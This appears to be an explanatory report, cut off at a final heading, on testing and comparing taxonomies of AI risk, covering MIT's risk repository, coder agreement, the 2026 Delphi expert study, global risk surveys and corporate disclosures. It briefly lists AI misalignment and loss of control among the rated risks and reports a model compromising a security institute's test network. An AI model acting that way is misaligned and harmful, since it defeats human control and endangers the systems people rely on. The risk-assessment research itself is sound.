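Sorting threats by cause helps to choose a safeguard. Suppose a hospital's network goes down and doctors lose access to their patients' records. If an attacker used AI to break in, the AI's developer might prevent the next attack by checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious requests. If a shared AI system failed after a faulty update, those checks would not help, and the supplier would need to test its updates better.

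Sorting threats by the domain they affect helps to choose which institution should respond. If hospital software fails, for example, patients need care whatever the cause. A health ministry probably can't repair the software, but it can start moving patients to other hospitals before the software is fixed or anyone knows whether there was an attacker.

Tracing a pathway helps to find where to intervene. Suppose that in any year there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker obtains an unrestricted model and targets the hospital, a 50 percent chance that such an attacker gets in, and a 40 percent chance that the backups then fail. The chance of losing the records this way is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4). Halving any one of the three figures would reduce it to 2 percent, so the hospital can start with whichever is easiest to halve. It cannot control who obtains a model, and rebuilding its network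 might take years, but it could test its backups next week. Working backups would also save the records after a faulty update, because both pathways lead to lost records only if the backups fail.

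## How can one tell whether a taxonomy is any good?

A taxonomy can suit its purpose in principle and still work badly. A health ministry might sensibly sort AI failures by the service they disrupt, but leave out ambulances, or define "hospital care" so loosely that two officials put the same failure in different categories.

Researchers use four tests to catch such problems. They check whether every risk has a group (coverage), whether the groups really differ (separation), whether people who sort the same items independently get the same result (agreement), and whether the groups help someone do a stated job, such as auditing a product (usefulness).

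### Coverage

To test a taxonomy's coverage, a researcher needs a list of risks from another source. The MIT repository is the usual choice because of its size. It began in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 frameworks, reached 1,612 from 65 by March 2025, and now has 1,725 from 74. These totals count a risk again each time another framework lists it, so if 40 frameworks mention privacy, the database has at least 40 entries on it.

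The first version had 23 subdomains. The team has since added 948 risks but only one new subdomain, for multi-agent risks. This is some evidence that the subdomains cover most of what people write about. But people who write frameworks read each other's work, so they may all have overlooked the same risks.

Individual frameworks address 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, according to *The AI risk repository*, and the broadest covers 20. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported at the repository's launch that even the most thorough framework missed about 30 percent of the risks. Some frameworks are narrow for good reason, since a list of risks from chatbots doesn't need to cover autonomous weapons.

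The gaps also depend on who writes the list. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and existing harms, while safety papers mostly address dangers that more capable systems might pose. An AI model classified about 95 percent of the papers as not engaging with the tensions between the fields. Someone who learned the subject from one field could easily leave out risks that researchers in the other consider obvious.

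### What the five groups leave out

The five-group scheme has no obvious place for several risks that the repository lists. The simplest fix would be to put them all in the social group, which covers harm to people's rights and trust. The shares in this table come from the 2025 edition of the repository, which had 65 frameworks.

| Missing risk | Frameworks that cover it | Does it fit the social group? |
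|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 63% | Yes, because unfair treatment harms people's rights |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | Mostly, but a leaked trade secret is an economic loss |
| Concentrated power | 41% | Only in part |
| Environmental damage | 38% | Rarely |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | 3% | No, because the definition covers only people |

Concentrated power is hard to classify because the right group depends on who holds the power. A government that uses AI to watch its critics poses a social risk because it harms people's rights. A company that corners the market for AI models poses an economic risk, and a country that gains a decisive lead over its rivals poses a geopolitical one.

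Environmental damage fits the scheme badly. A data centre that drains a town's wells arguably violates the residents' right to water, but one that drains a marsh where nobody lives harms no one's rights or trust. This is a gap in the scheme because the usual definition of a global risk explicitly includes harm to natural resources.

AI welfare is the concern that some AI systems might be able to suffer, or have other interests that people could harm. Only two of the repository's 74 documents discuss it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which built a taxonomy from Reddit comments and compared it with MIT's, found no match for it. The subject could matter even if few people raise it, but the scheme can consistently leave it out because the definition of a global risk mentions only people, output and natural resources.

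A designer could close most of the gaps by rewriting the social group to cover any harm to people or nature, but very broad groups do little to distinguish one risk from another. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, asked 26 workers to classify five workplace risks each, using three taxonomies. The workers nearly always found a category that fitted, but when they used MIT's seven domains, 52 percent of their choices fell in one, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A manager who received those results would learn little from the label on most of the risks.

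### Open labelling

Another way to look for missing groups is to have a coder describe each risk without seeing the taxonomy. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) did this in *The AI Risk Observatory*, which studied what UK companies write about AI in their annual reports. To check the ten fixed risk categories used in their main analysis, they gave an AI model 100 passages about AI risk and told it to invent its own labels.

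The model labelled 96 of the passages and produced 107 different labels. Many were near-duplicates, such as "AI fraud exposure" and "generative AI fraud risk". The researchers merged them by hand into eight themes, including cybersecurity, regulation and effects on the workforce. None of the themes pointed to a missing category.

Four of the ten fixed categories never appeared: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact, and national security. The last two are rare in annual reports, so a sample of 96 passages could easily miss them. Operational failures are common, though. Using the fixed list, the researchers found this risk in 24 percent of all 2025 reports, more than half of those that mentioned any AI risk.

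Either the model identified operational failures only when it had a heading for them, or the researchers merged them into another theme. In both cases, the result is a poor reason to delete the category. Open labelling is better for finding missing categories than for showing that an existing one is unnecessary.

### Testing against real incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker tests categories against past incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. There are too many reports for people to read them all, so a language model reads them and rates the harm in each incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* sets out 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from a scheme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the MIT team added the other three.

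Here is where each type would most naturally go in the five-group scheme.

| Group | Types of harm in the tracker |
|---|---|
| Geopolitical | None |
| Economic | Financial loss; property damage |
| Technological | Damage to infrastructure |
| Social | Unequal treatment; civil rights; democracy; privacy; malicious content; harm to people's knowledge |
| Existential | None |
| No clear group | Physical harm; psychological harm; child sexual exploitation and abuse; environmental damage |

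Nearly half of the types fall in the social group, and four have no clear place. Three of those four are direct injuries to people, so the lack of a heading for health may be the scheme's most serious omission. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a hundred million people could injure many of them, though people at a workshop on global risks might not notice the omission because most such injuries affect one person at a time.

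The tracker rates effects on national security separately and treats extreme severity as a level rather than a type, so the empty rows don't show that the geopolitical and existential groups are useless.

Slow harms are largely absent from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed a version with 1,498 incidents, of which only 24 were in the domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm. Yet 76 percent of the frameworks in the 2025 repository cover that domain, more than any other domain. The tracker also reports that only one incident has scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

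The main reason is that the tracker rates one incident at a time. Suppose 100,000 firms each leave ten posts unfilled because AI can do the work. A million jobs would be gone, but no single event would be large enough for a journalist to report. The MIT team gives job displacement as its example of a harm the scale cannot capture. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that databases built from news stories overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. So although a long list of incidents can prove that a taxonomy needs a group, the group may be needed even if no incidents are listed.

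### Separation

La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether the 15 categories in their taxonomy were distinct. They first compared the words in the definitions, giving more weight to unusual ones. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), the average similarity between two categories was 0.01.

Definitions can mean the same thing without sharing any words, as "skill erosion" and "deskilling" do. The researchers therefore used a language model to turn each definition into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. By this measure the average similarity was 0.24, which they considered limited.

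The average similarity between category definitions can hide a serious overlap between two of them. Fifteen categories make 105 pairs, so if two categories had identical definitions and no other pair shared a word, the average would still be about 0.01 (1 ÷ 105). The most similar pair is more informative than the average because coders are most likely to disagree when choosing between those two categories.

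A more basic problem is that both measures compare definitions rather than events. The working definitions of "geopolitical" and "economic" have almost no words in common, yet the Binance theft fits both. To test whether the groups separate real events, researchers need to have coders label some, allowing several labels for each, and count how often each pair of labels occurs together.

### Risks, mechanisms and causes

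Groups can also overlap because their entries are different kinds of thing. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that most taxonomies mix risks, mechanisms and causes. They define a risk as the harm itself, a mechanism as a way that harm comes about, and a cause as a condition further back. Their example is a list that puts "dataset bias" (a mechanism) beside "discriminatory outcomes" (a risk) and "lack of team diversity" (a cause). An auditor using that list could record one problem three times.

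The usual entries in the five-group scheme are just as mixed.

| Entry | Kind of thing | Harm that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI race between states (geopolitical) | Cause | Accidents with untested weapons |
| Cyberterrorism (geopolitical) | Mechanism | A blackout |
| Financial manipulation (economic) | Mechanism | Investors' losses |
| Job loss (economic) | Harm | – |
| Infrastructure fragility (technological) | Cause | A blackout |
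| Deepfake-driven distrust (social) | Harm, named with its mechanism | – |
| Loss of control (existential) | Mechanism | Human extinction |

Cyberterrorism and infrastructure fragility can both lead to a blackout, and often to the same one, because terrorists are more likely to succeed against a fragile network. Two teams could each spend a year studying one of these entries and end up planning for the same blackout.

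Galdon Clavell and colleagues list only harms as entries and record the mechanisms under each one. "Loss of electricity" would be one entry, with an attack and a faulty update as two of its mechanisms. That would remove the duplication, though the line between a harm and a mechanism is not always sharp. Distrust, for example, is bad in itself, but it can also stop people from following good advice in an epidemic. The taxonomy, from the auditing company Eticas, doesn't fully follow the rule. One of its ten top-level categories, "Organisational Readiness", covers a company's skills and leadership and looks more like a cause than a harm.

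### Agreement between coders

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two coders put in the same group. This makes coders look better than they are, because they would sometimes agree even if they guessed. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, for which *SoK* (2026), a paper on responses to cyberattacks, gives the standard formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

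Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into just two groups.

| | Coder B: technological | Coder B: social |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: technological | 55 | 5 |
| Coder A: social | 15 | 25 |

The two coders agreed on 80 of the 100 incidents, labelling 55 "technological" and 25 "social". Coder A chose "technological" 60 percent of the time and coder B 70 percent. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have picked "technological" for 42 percent of incidents (0.6 × 0.7) and "social" for 12 percent (0.4 × 0.3), so they would have agreed 54 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 as almost perfect.

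The correction matters most for rare groups. Suppose the coders decide whether each of 100 threats is existential. Both say yes to one threat, coder A alone says yes to another, coder B alone says yes to two others, and both say no to the remaining 96. They agree 97 percent of the time, but kappa is only 0.39, because nearly all the agreement comes from threats that are plainly not existential.

Published agreement scores vary widely. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models to sort incidents into MIT's 24 subdomains, and the models agreed with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. Both were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they may make the same mistakes. But the main model also agreed with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels in the study. This is encouraging for the MIT taxonomy, whose creators acknowledged in March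 2026 that they had not formally tested whether outsiders could use it reliably.

Severity seems to be harder to judge. In the pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31, even on a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They agreed more, at 0.56, when assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels. If experts disagree this much about incidents that have already happened, they will probably disagree more about the severity of future ones, which is a practical difficulty for any scheme that makes severity a second axis.

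Coders also seem to find harms easier to classify than mechanisms. Two people coded 150 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI system had failed. News reports usually describe what happened to the victim, but the technical fault may never become public.

When coders can give several labels, researchers often measure overlap, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. Jaworski and Sutton found an average overlap of only 0.33 between an AI model and a person on their ten risk categories. Extra labels alone can produce a score this low. If the person chose "cybersecurity" and the model chose "cybersecurity" plus two others, the passage would score 0.33. The model did tend to add labels, and many of the extra ones were valid.

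High agreement between coders does not prove that a taxonomy is sound, because they may agree only by following the same convention. They would also agree perfectly if they sorted incidents by the first letter of the company's name. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer and the author independently gave the same labels to all 20 incidents in a sample. Yet the engineer considered four of them ambiguous, including cases where an AI system invented legal citations. The mechanism pointed to one class and the legal consequences to another.

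### Usefulness for a stated task

Allmendinger and colleagues used MIT's categories to study whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. They matched 1,901 incidents to the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and tried categories of different sizes.

| What counts as a matching warning | Incidents with no matching warning |
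|---|---|
| The same one of 24 subdomains | 50% |
| The same one of 7 domains | 42% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% |

Broad categories make companies look more candid about AI risks. With only a few groups, a company's warning that its chatbot may give wrong answers could count as a warning about damage to public debate. Five groups would probably be too coarse for judging how candid companies are.

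An auditor needs categories that lead to a test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of personal data leaks, using published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. When researchers put email addresses into the conversation and then asked for them, the model revealed none. It revealed 51 percent after seeing one example of such a leak, and 84 percent after three. The auditors grade the worst result rather than the 45 percent average, because an attacker would use the method that works.

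One rule for a taxonomy is to split any category that would need two different testing methods. Under that rule, the social risk category would have to be split, because auditors measure discrimination by comparing outcomes for different groups of people, while measuring distrust requires a survey.

For monitoring, a category has to define something countable. Mengesha and colleagues turn each harm into a question with a fixed form, such as how many conversations a year there are in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encourages them or fails to discourage them. A question as broad as how much social risk there was this year can't be answered with a similar count.

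Ease of use is a weaker test. Workers in La Malfa and colleagues' study rated the new workplace taxonomy 5.75 out of 7 for ease, compared with 5.46 for an older taxonomy of generative AI risks. When they had a preference, they chose the new one in 54 of 84 comparisons. One doctor said it captured the danger to patients from a wrong prescription, while MIT's taxonomy emphasised the technical failure. But the difference in ratings was small, and all the risks came from workplaces, which gave the workplace taxonomy an advantage.

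### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have tested the five-group scheme. Claims about its strengths and weaknesses therefore rest on argument, and nobody knows how often two people using it would put the same risk in the same group.

A good test would need about 300 real incidents, plus perhaps 100 written scenarios for slow harms and for extreme ones that have never happened. With the figures in the two-group example, kappa would have a margin of error of about ±0.54 with only ten incidents, which makes the score almost meaningless. With 300, the margin would be about ±0.10.

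The coders should not have helped to design the scheme, and they should work in three teams. One team would see only the five headings, the second would also get the working definitions, and the third would get both plus a rule, such as "classify each threat by who finally suffers". If kappa, which measures agreement within each team, rose sharply from one team to the next, the scheme's main problem would be poor instructions, which are easy to fix. If it stayed low even with the rule, the problem would be the groups themselves.

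A test of the five groups should let every coder answer "none of these", and the share of those answers would measure coverage. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) offers a useful example. Three AI models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 types of risk or marked them as out of scope, and the researchers treated disagreement among the models as a sign that a case was ambiguous. Letting coders choose several groups in a second round of the five-group test would show which groups usually occur together.

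Testing whether the taxonomy is useful would require a separate experiment. Researchers could give officials a set of safety plans and a list of threats, and ask them which threats the plans fail to address. Half the officials would get the list sorted under the five headings, and the other half in random order. If both halves found the same number of gaps in the same time, the headings would have made no difference to that task.

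## Does the grouping change which risks get attention?

How finely a list's designer splits each subject can determine which risks rank highest, even if the headings make no difference to the gaps officials find.

### AI's different ranks in one survey

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. They ranked 8th when respondents picked the most likely global crisis of 2026. Misinformation and disinformation, much of which now involves AI, ranked 2nd over two years and 4th over ten.

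AI's 8th and 30th places come from different questions, so they don't conflict even though 2026 falls within the two-year period. Only 4 percent of respondents picked AI as the most likely crisis for 2026, but that was enough for 8th place because the votes were widely spread. The two-year rank of 30th was based on average severity scores, so a few very worried respondents made little difference.

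The Forum offers two explanations for the low two-year rank. Respondents may think AI's harms are still fairly distant, or they may count them under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the low rank is poor evidence that people are unconcerned about AI. For example, someone who fears AI-made propaganda most could rate misinformation 7 out of 7 and AI only 3, for its remaining harms. The ranks alone don't show how many people answered this way.

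Asking about a whole category can also give a different impression from asking about the risks in it. About 32 percent of respondents expected a calm or stable technological outlook over the next two years, a result the Forum describes as relatively positive. Yet two of the risks it classes as technological, misinformation and cyber insecurity, ranked 2nd and 6th for the same period. Perhaps the word "technological" made respondents think more of new inventions than of propaganda.

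### How splitting and merging entries can move a rank

Moving a risk to another category, as the Forum has sometimes done, changes the category totals but not the risk's own rank. Splitting or merging entries can change the rank even if nobody has changed their mind.

When each respondent picks one risk, splitting an entry divides its votes. These are five of the Forum's results for 2026.

| Entry | Respondents who picked it |
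|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 18% |
| State-based armed conflict | 14% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% |
| Cyber insecurity | 3% |

If the World Economic Forum had merged the last three risks into one entry and the same people had picked it, that entry would have received 14 percent and tied for second place. Small changes matter even more lower down the full results, where twelve risks received about 1 percent each and a handful of votes could move any of them several places.

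When respondents score every risk, splitting one risk into several doesn't divide its score, but it can push other risks down the ranking. Over the ten-year horizon, the top three places went to extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems. If a single environmental entry had replaced all three and still come first, AI would have risen from 5th to 3rd with the same score.

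Keeping the three environmental risks separate makes sense, since flood defences do little to save a threatened species. But it also means that the number of environmental risks in the top ten partly reflects how many environmental entries the Forum wrote.

### How the MIT Delphi study worked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared AI risks with each other instead of treating AI as a single risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository as their list of risks.

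They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. Suppose an expert first gives a risk a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Before the next round, the expert sees a chart in which most of the others gave less than 10 percent, and reads comments explaining why. The expert can then lower the estimate, or keep it and give reasons that may persuade the others. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher has less reason to defer to a famous professor.

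The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. These were some of the thresholds for the top two levels.

| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 1 million | More than 1 million |
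| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Infrastructure | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
| Democracy | Authoritarian takeover | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can reverse |

MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. A $100 billion loss therefore counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. That loss is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output and far below the threshold for an existential risk. Saeri and colleagues concede that irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

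### What the experts concluded

The experts first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no new AI-specific precautions. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They then assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Expected severity fell for every risk, but the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

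| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 percent were environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent. The five-group scheme has gaps on environmental damage and concentrated power, so a government that relied on it could overlook two of the five risks that remained highest. But the environmental estimate is among the weakest, because only 34 experts said they knew enough to judge that risk.

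The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order is uncertain. The effect of mitigations is also uncertain, because the researchers deliberately left "mitigations" vague and experts may have imagined very different policies.

The experts also chose up to three risks from the whole list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by disinformation and influence at 22.1 percent. Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) was chosen by 21.6 percent. If those last two had been one entry, between 22.1 and 43.7 percent would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both. The combined entry would have ranked first unless more than about three-quarters of those who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation. But if dangerous capabilities, at 21.6 percent,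 had also been merged with weapons and cyberattacks, that entry could have ranked first instead.

### How far to trust the estimates

Experts can agree and still be wrong. This panel's members know a lot about AI risks, but few have a record of accurate forecasting. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. Some of the panel's experts had volunteered. Each expert estimated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people may have entered those fields because the dangers worried them. Most of the experts lived in Europe or North America.

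Saeri and colleagues report that their averages were broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. That is reassuring about the general scale, but an estimate of 10 percent in their study could still be 1 percent on a platform. General forecasters, though, may not know enough to compare 24 technical risks.

Some of the estimates could also be too low. The experts finished them in November 2025, about a year before a model compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every run. If they had seen that result, they might well have given cyberattacks a higher figure.

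Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, question whether governments should rely so heavily on such probabilities, because past evidence is limited, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict their behaviour in use. They suggest strengthening society so that it can limit and recover from harm even when nobody can predict the cause. But policymakers still have to decide which weaknesses to fix first, and for that, rough expert estimates are probably better than none.

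### What eighteen 10 percent risks add up to

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the study's risks overlap, so adding up its results can't show that one is almost certain. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance that at least one would happen would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 entries described the same event in different words, the chance would be only 10 percent.

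Partial overlap gives figures in between. Here each group of entries describes a single event, and the events are independent.

| Separate events behind the 18 entries | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 18 | 85% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 1 | 10% |

Risks can also be linked without being the same event. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI becomes much more powerful by 2030. If it does, each of the 18 risks has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them can. Each risk still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49 percent (0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁸)).

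Categories in the MIT list clearly overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If regulation was weak and the developer had released the system too early to beat a competitor, the same attack would also fit "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", so one disaster could account for four entries.

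This makes 85 percent a poor estimate, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near 10 percent. Readers can't work out the true figure from the study's list, because the researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. They warn against inferring a high probability from the 18 results and say the outcomes are probably correlated. Asking about the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have been more informative on this point than listing more risks.

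### Different lists, different top risks

The United Nations and the French insurer AXA also published surveys of global risks in 2026. The UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks, and AXA surveyed thousands of experts and members of the public about emerging risks.

| Survey | Entry for AI | Top risk | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, over two years | AI technologies | Geoeconomic confrontation | 30th |
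| World Economic Forum, over ten years | AI technologies | Extreme weather events | 5th |
| UN, by importance | AI and frontier technologies | Climate change inaction | Below 1st |
| AXA, experts | AI and big data | AI and big data | 1st |
| AXA, public | AI and big data | Climate change | 2nd |

Each survey words its AI entry differently. The UN combines AI with other frontier technologies, which the Forum lists separately. AXA combines AI with big data, so someone worried mainly about companies collecting personal information might choose that entry too. AXA also asks about emerging risks, which probably favours a fast-changing technology over an old danger such as war.

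Timing could also explain some of the difference. The Forum published its results in January 2026 and AXA published in October, after months of rapid progress in AI. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), AI rose in a year from fourth to first among experts and from seventh to second among the public. If AXA kept the AI entry the same in both years, this rise is better evidence that opinions changed than any comparison between AXA and the Forum.

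Reports on the same survey can emphasize different risks. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News article, ranked large-scale war as respondents' greatest fear, but the United Nations' summary ranks climate change inaction as the most important of the 28 risks. War rose most on the measure of how soon people expected it. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), it had climbed 16 places on that measure since the 2024 survey, and 36 percent of respondents expected it within a year.

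AI is more prominent in the UN survey's ranking of institutional preparedness. Respondents ranked the 28 risks from best to worst by how well prepared international institutions were for them. Concentration of power through technology came 22nd, AI and frontier technologies 24th, and a breakdown of cybersecurity 26th. A minister looking for the weakest areas of preparedness could reasonably start with these risks, even if others rank higher for importance.

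The UN's first report classed misinformation as a political risk, but the Forum and the five-group scheme do not, so category totals can't be compared between the surveys.

### How much news coverage existential risk receives

News coverage is another measure of attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported harm or risk from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of them, societal risks in 50.6 percent and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

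Existential risks made up only about 3.5 percent of the individual risks mentioned. They appeared in a larger share of articles, because an article usually mentioned about three risks. A campaigner could cite whichever figure suited their argument.

"Societal" came first partly because the category was broad. It included economic risks, which appeared in about 25 percent of articles, as well as deception and manipulation. If economic risks had their own group, as in the five-group scheme, the societal share could fall as low as 25 percent, and legal and rights-related risks, at 32.9 percent, might come first.

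The researchers started with 12 categories but reported only the six that their AI model could recognise reliably. One of the omitted categories covered concentration of power, so the results do not show how often journalists wrote about it. The study does not cover most of 2025 or any of 2026, and the balance of coverage may have changed since then.

### Which institution gets which group

Four of the five groups roughly match parts of a government, and of a large company.

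| Group | Government bodies that usually lead | Company department | A threat that could fall between offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical | Foreign and defence ministries, intelligence agencies | Security | A state's theft from a private exchange |
| Economic | Finance ministry, central bank, market regulators | Finance | Trading programs that learn to collude |
| Technological | Cyber agency, telecoms and energy regulators | Engineering | One AI supplier shared by banks and hospitals |
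| Social | Justice and education ministries, privacy and election regulators | Legal, human resources | A fake video that starts a run on a bank |
| Existential | No usual lead | A safety team, at some AI developers | A gradual handover of decisions to AI |

Regulators can each do their job well and still miss a threat that spans their sectors. Suppose 30 percent of the firms in each essential service use the same AI model. The energy regulator finds that 70 percent of power companies would keep working if the model failed, and the water, telecoms and banking regulators find the same in their sectors, so none of them is greatly alarmed. But a hospital needs power, water, phones and payments. If its four suppliers choose their models independently, there is only a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) that none of them uses the shared model. A failure would therefore disrupt at least one essential service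 at about three-quarters of hospitals, and no regulator could see this from its own sector's figures alone.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The Delphi experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it, both on scales from 1 to 5. They usually gave AI users and affected members of the public a 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but usually gave affected members of the public only a 2 or 3 for responsibility. They gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility, and did the same for a combined category of governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

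This kind of gap is normal. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares it with air travel, where passengers suffer most from a crash but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Compulsory standards, inspections and legal liability give those responsible for aviation safety a strong reason to act, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

For most of the 24 risks, the experts gave developers and governments the main responsibility. The group a risk is placed in therefore matters little for deciding which kind of company should act, but much more for deciding which part of a government should. The study doesn't show which part, because it treated all public bodies as one. The experts also gave a single score that combined who should act, who was able to, and who contributed to the harm, so the score can't show whether a regulator has a clear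 duty but no power to inspect a model.

Developers and governments could also fail together. Competition gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules. If they succeed, neither group acts, although each may say the other is responsible.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied which of the same 24 risks large companies mention in public. Their sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They used an AI model to help search 539 documents, mostly from early 2026 or before, and people checked every classification.

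Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. The top 100 mentioned discrimination most often (41 companies), followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

The threats followed through the five-group scheme received very uneven attention.

| Threat | Closest risks on the MIT list | Top 100 companies that acknowledged them |
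|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberterrorism | Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Financial manipulation | Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Learned collusion | Multi-agent risks | 1% |
| Infrastructure fragility | Unreliable AI; security flaws in AI | 18%; 15% |
| Deepfake-driven distrust | Loss of consensus reality | 0% |
| Loss of control | AI misalignment | 2% |

None of the top 100 companies mentioned concentration of power or competitive dynamics, which the Delphi experts placed among the five most severe risks. Overall, there was no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

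One possible reason is that companies notice risks that already belong to a department. Discrimination usually goes to lawyers and human resources, cyberattacks to the security team, and privacy to the data protection officer. Few companies have a department responsible for the loss of shared reality. But self-interest would produce much the same pattern. A discrimination lawsuit costs the company money, while concentrated power mainly harms everyone else, and a very powerful company has little reason to raise that risk.

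For each extra point that the Delphi experts gave a sector for vulnerability to a risk, its companies were about 7 percentage points more likely to acknowledge that risk. Responsibility for the risk made no apparent difference. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, a risk that developers are unusually well placed to address.

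A company that doesn't mention a risk in public documents may still be acting on it. Seventy-one of the top 100 companies described some precaution against AI risks, so at least three described precautions without naming any of the 24 risks. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers chose the companies. The results are much better evidence of what investors and regulators can see than of what companies do privately.

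The researchers propose three levels of disclosure. Every large company would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, then on risks to which its sector is vulnerable, and finally on risks it is responsible for because of its role in AI. A bank, for example, would report on cyberattacks and fraud, and also on risks from interacting AI systems if it used such systems.

Compulsory reporting can change behaviour. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European firms. Requiring companies to report AI risks may have less effect, because a company could acknowledge misalignment in one vague sentence, whereas emissions can be counted in tonnes.

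### Do familiar groups help institutions act?

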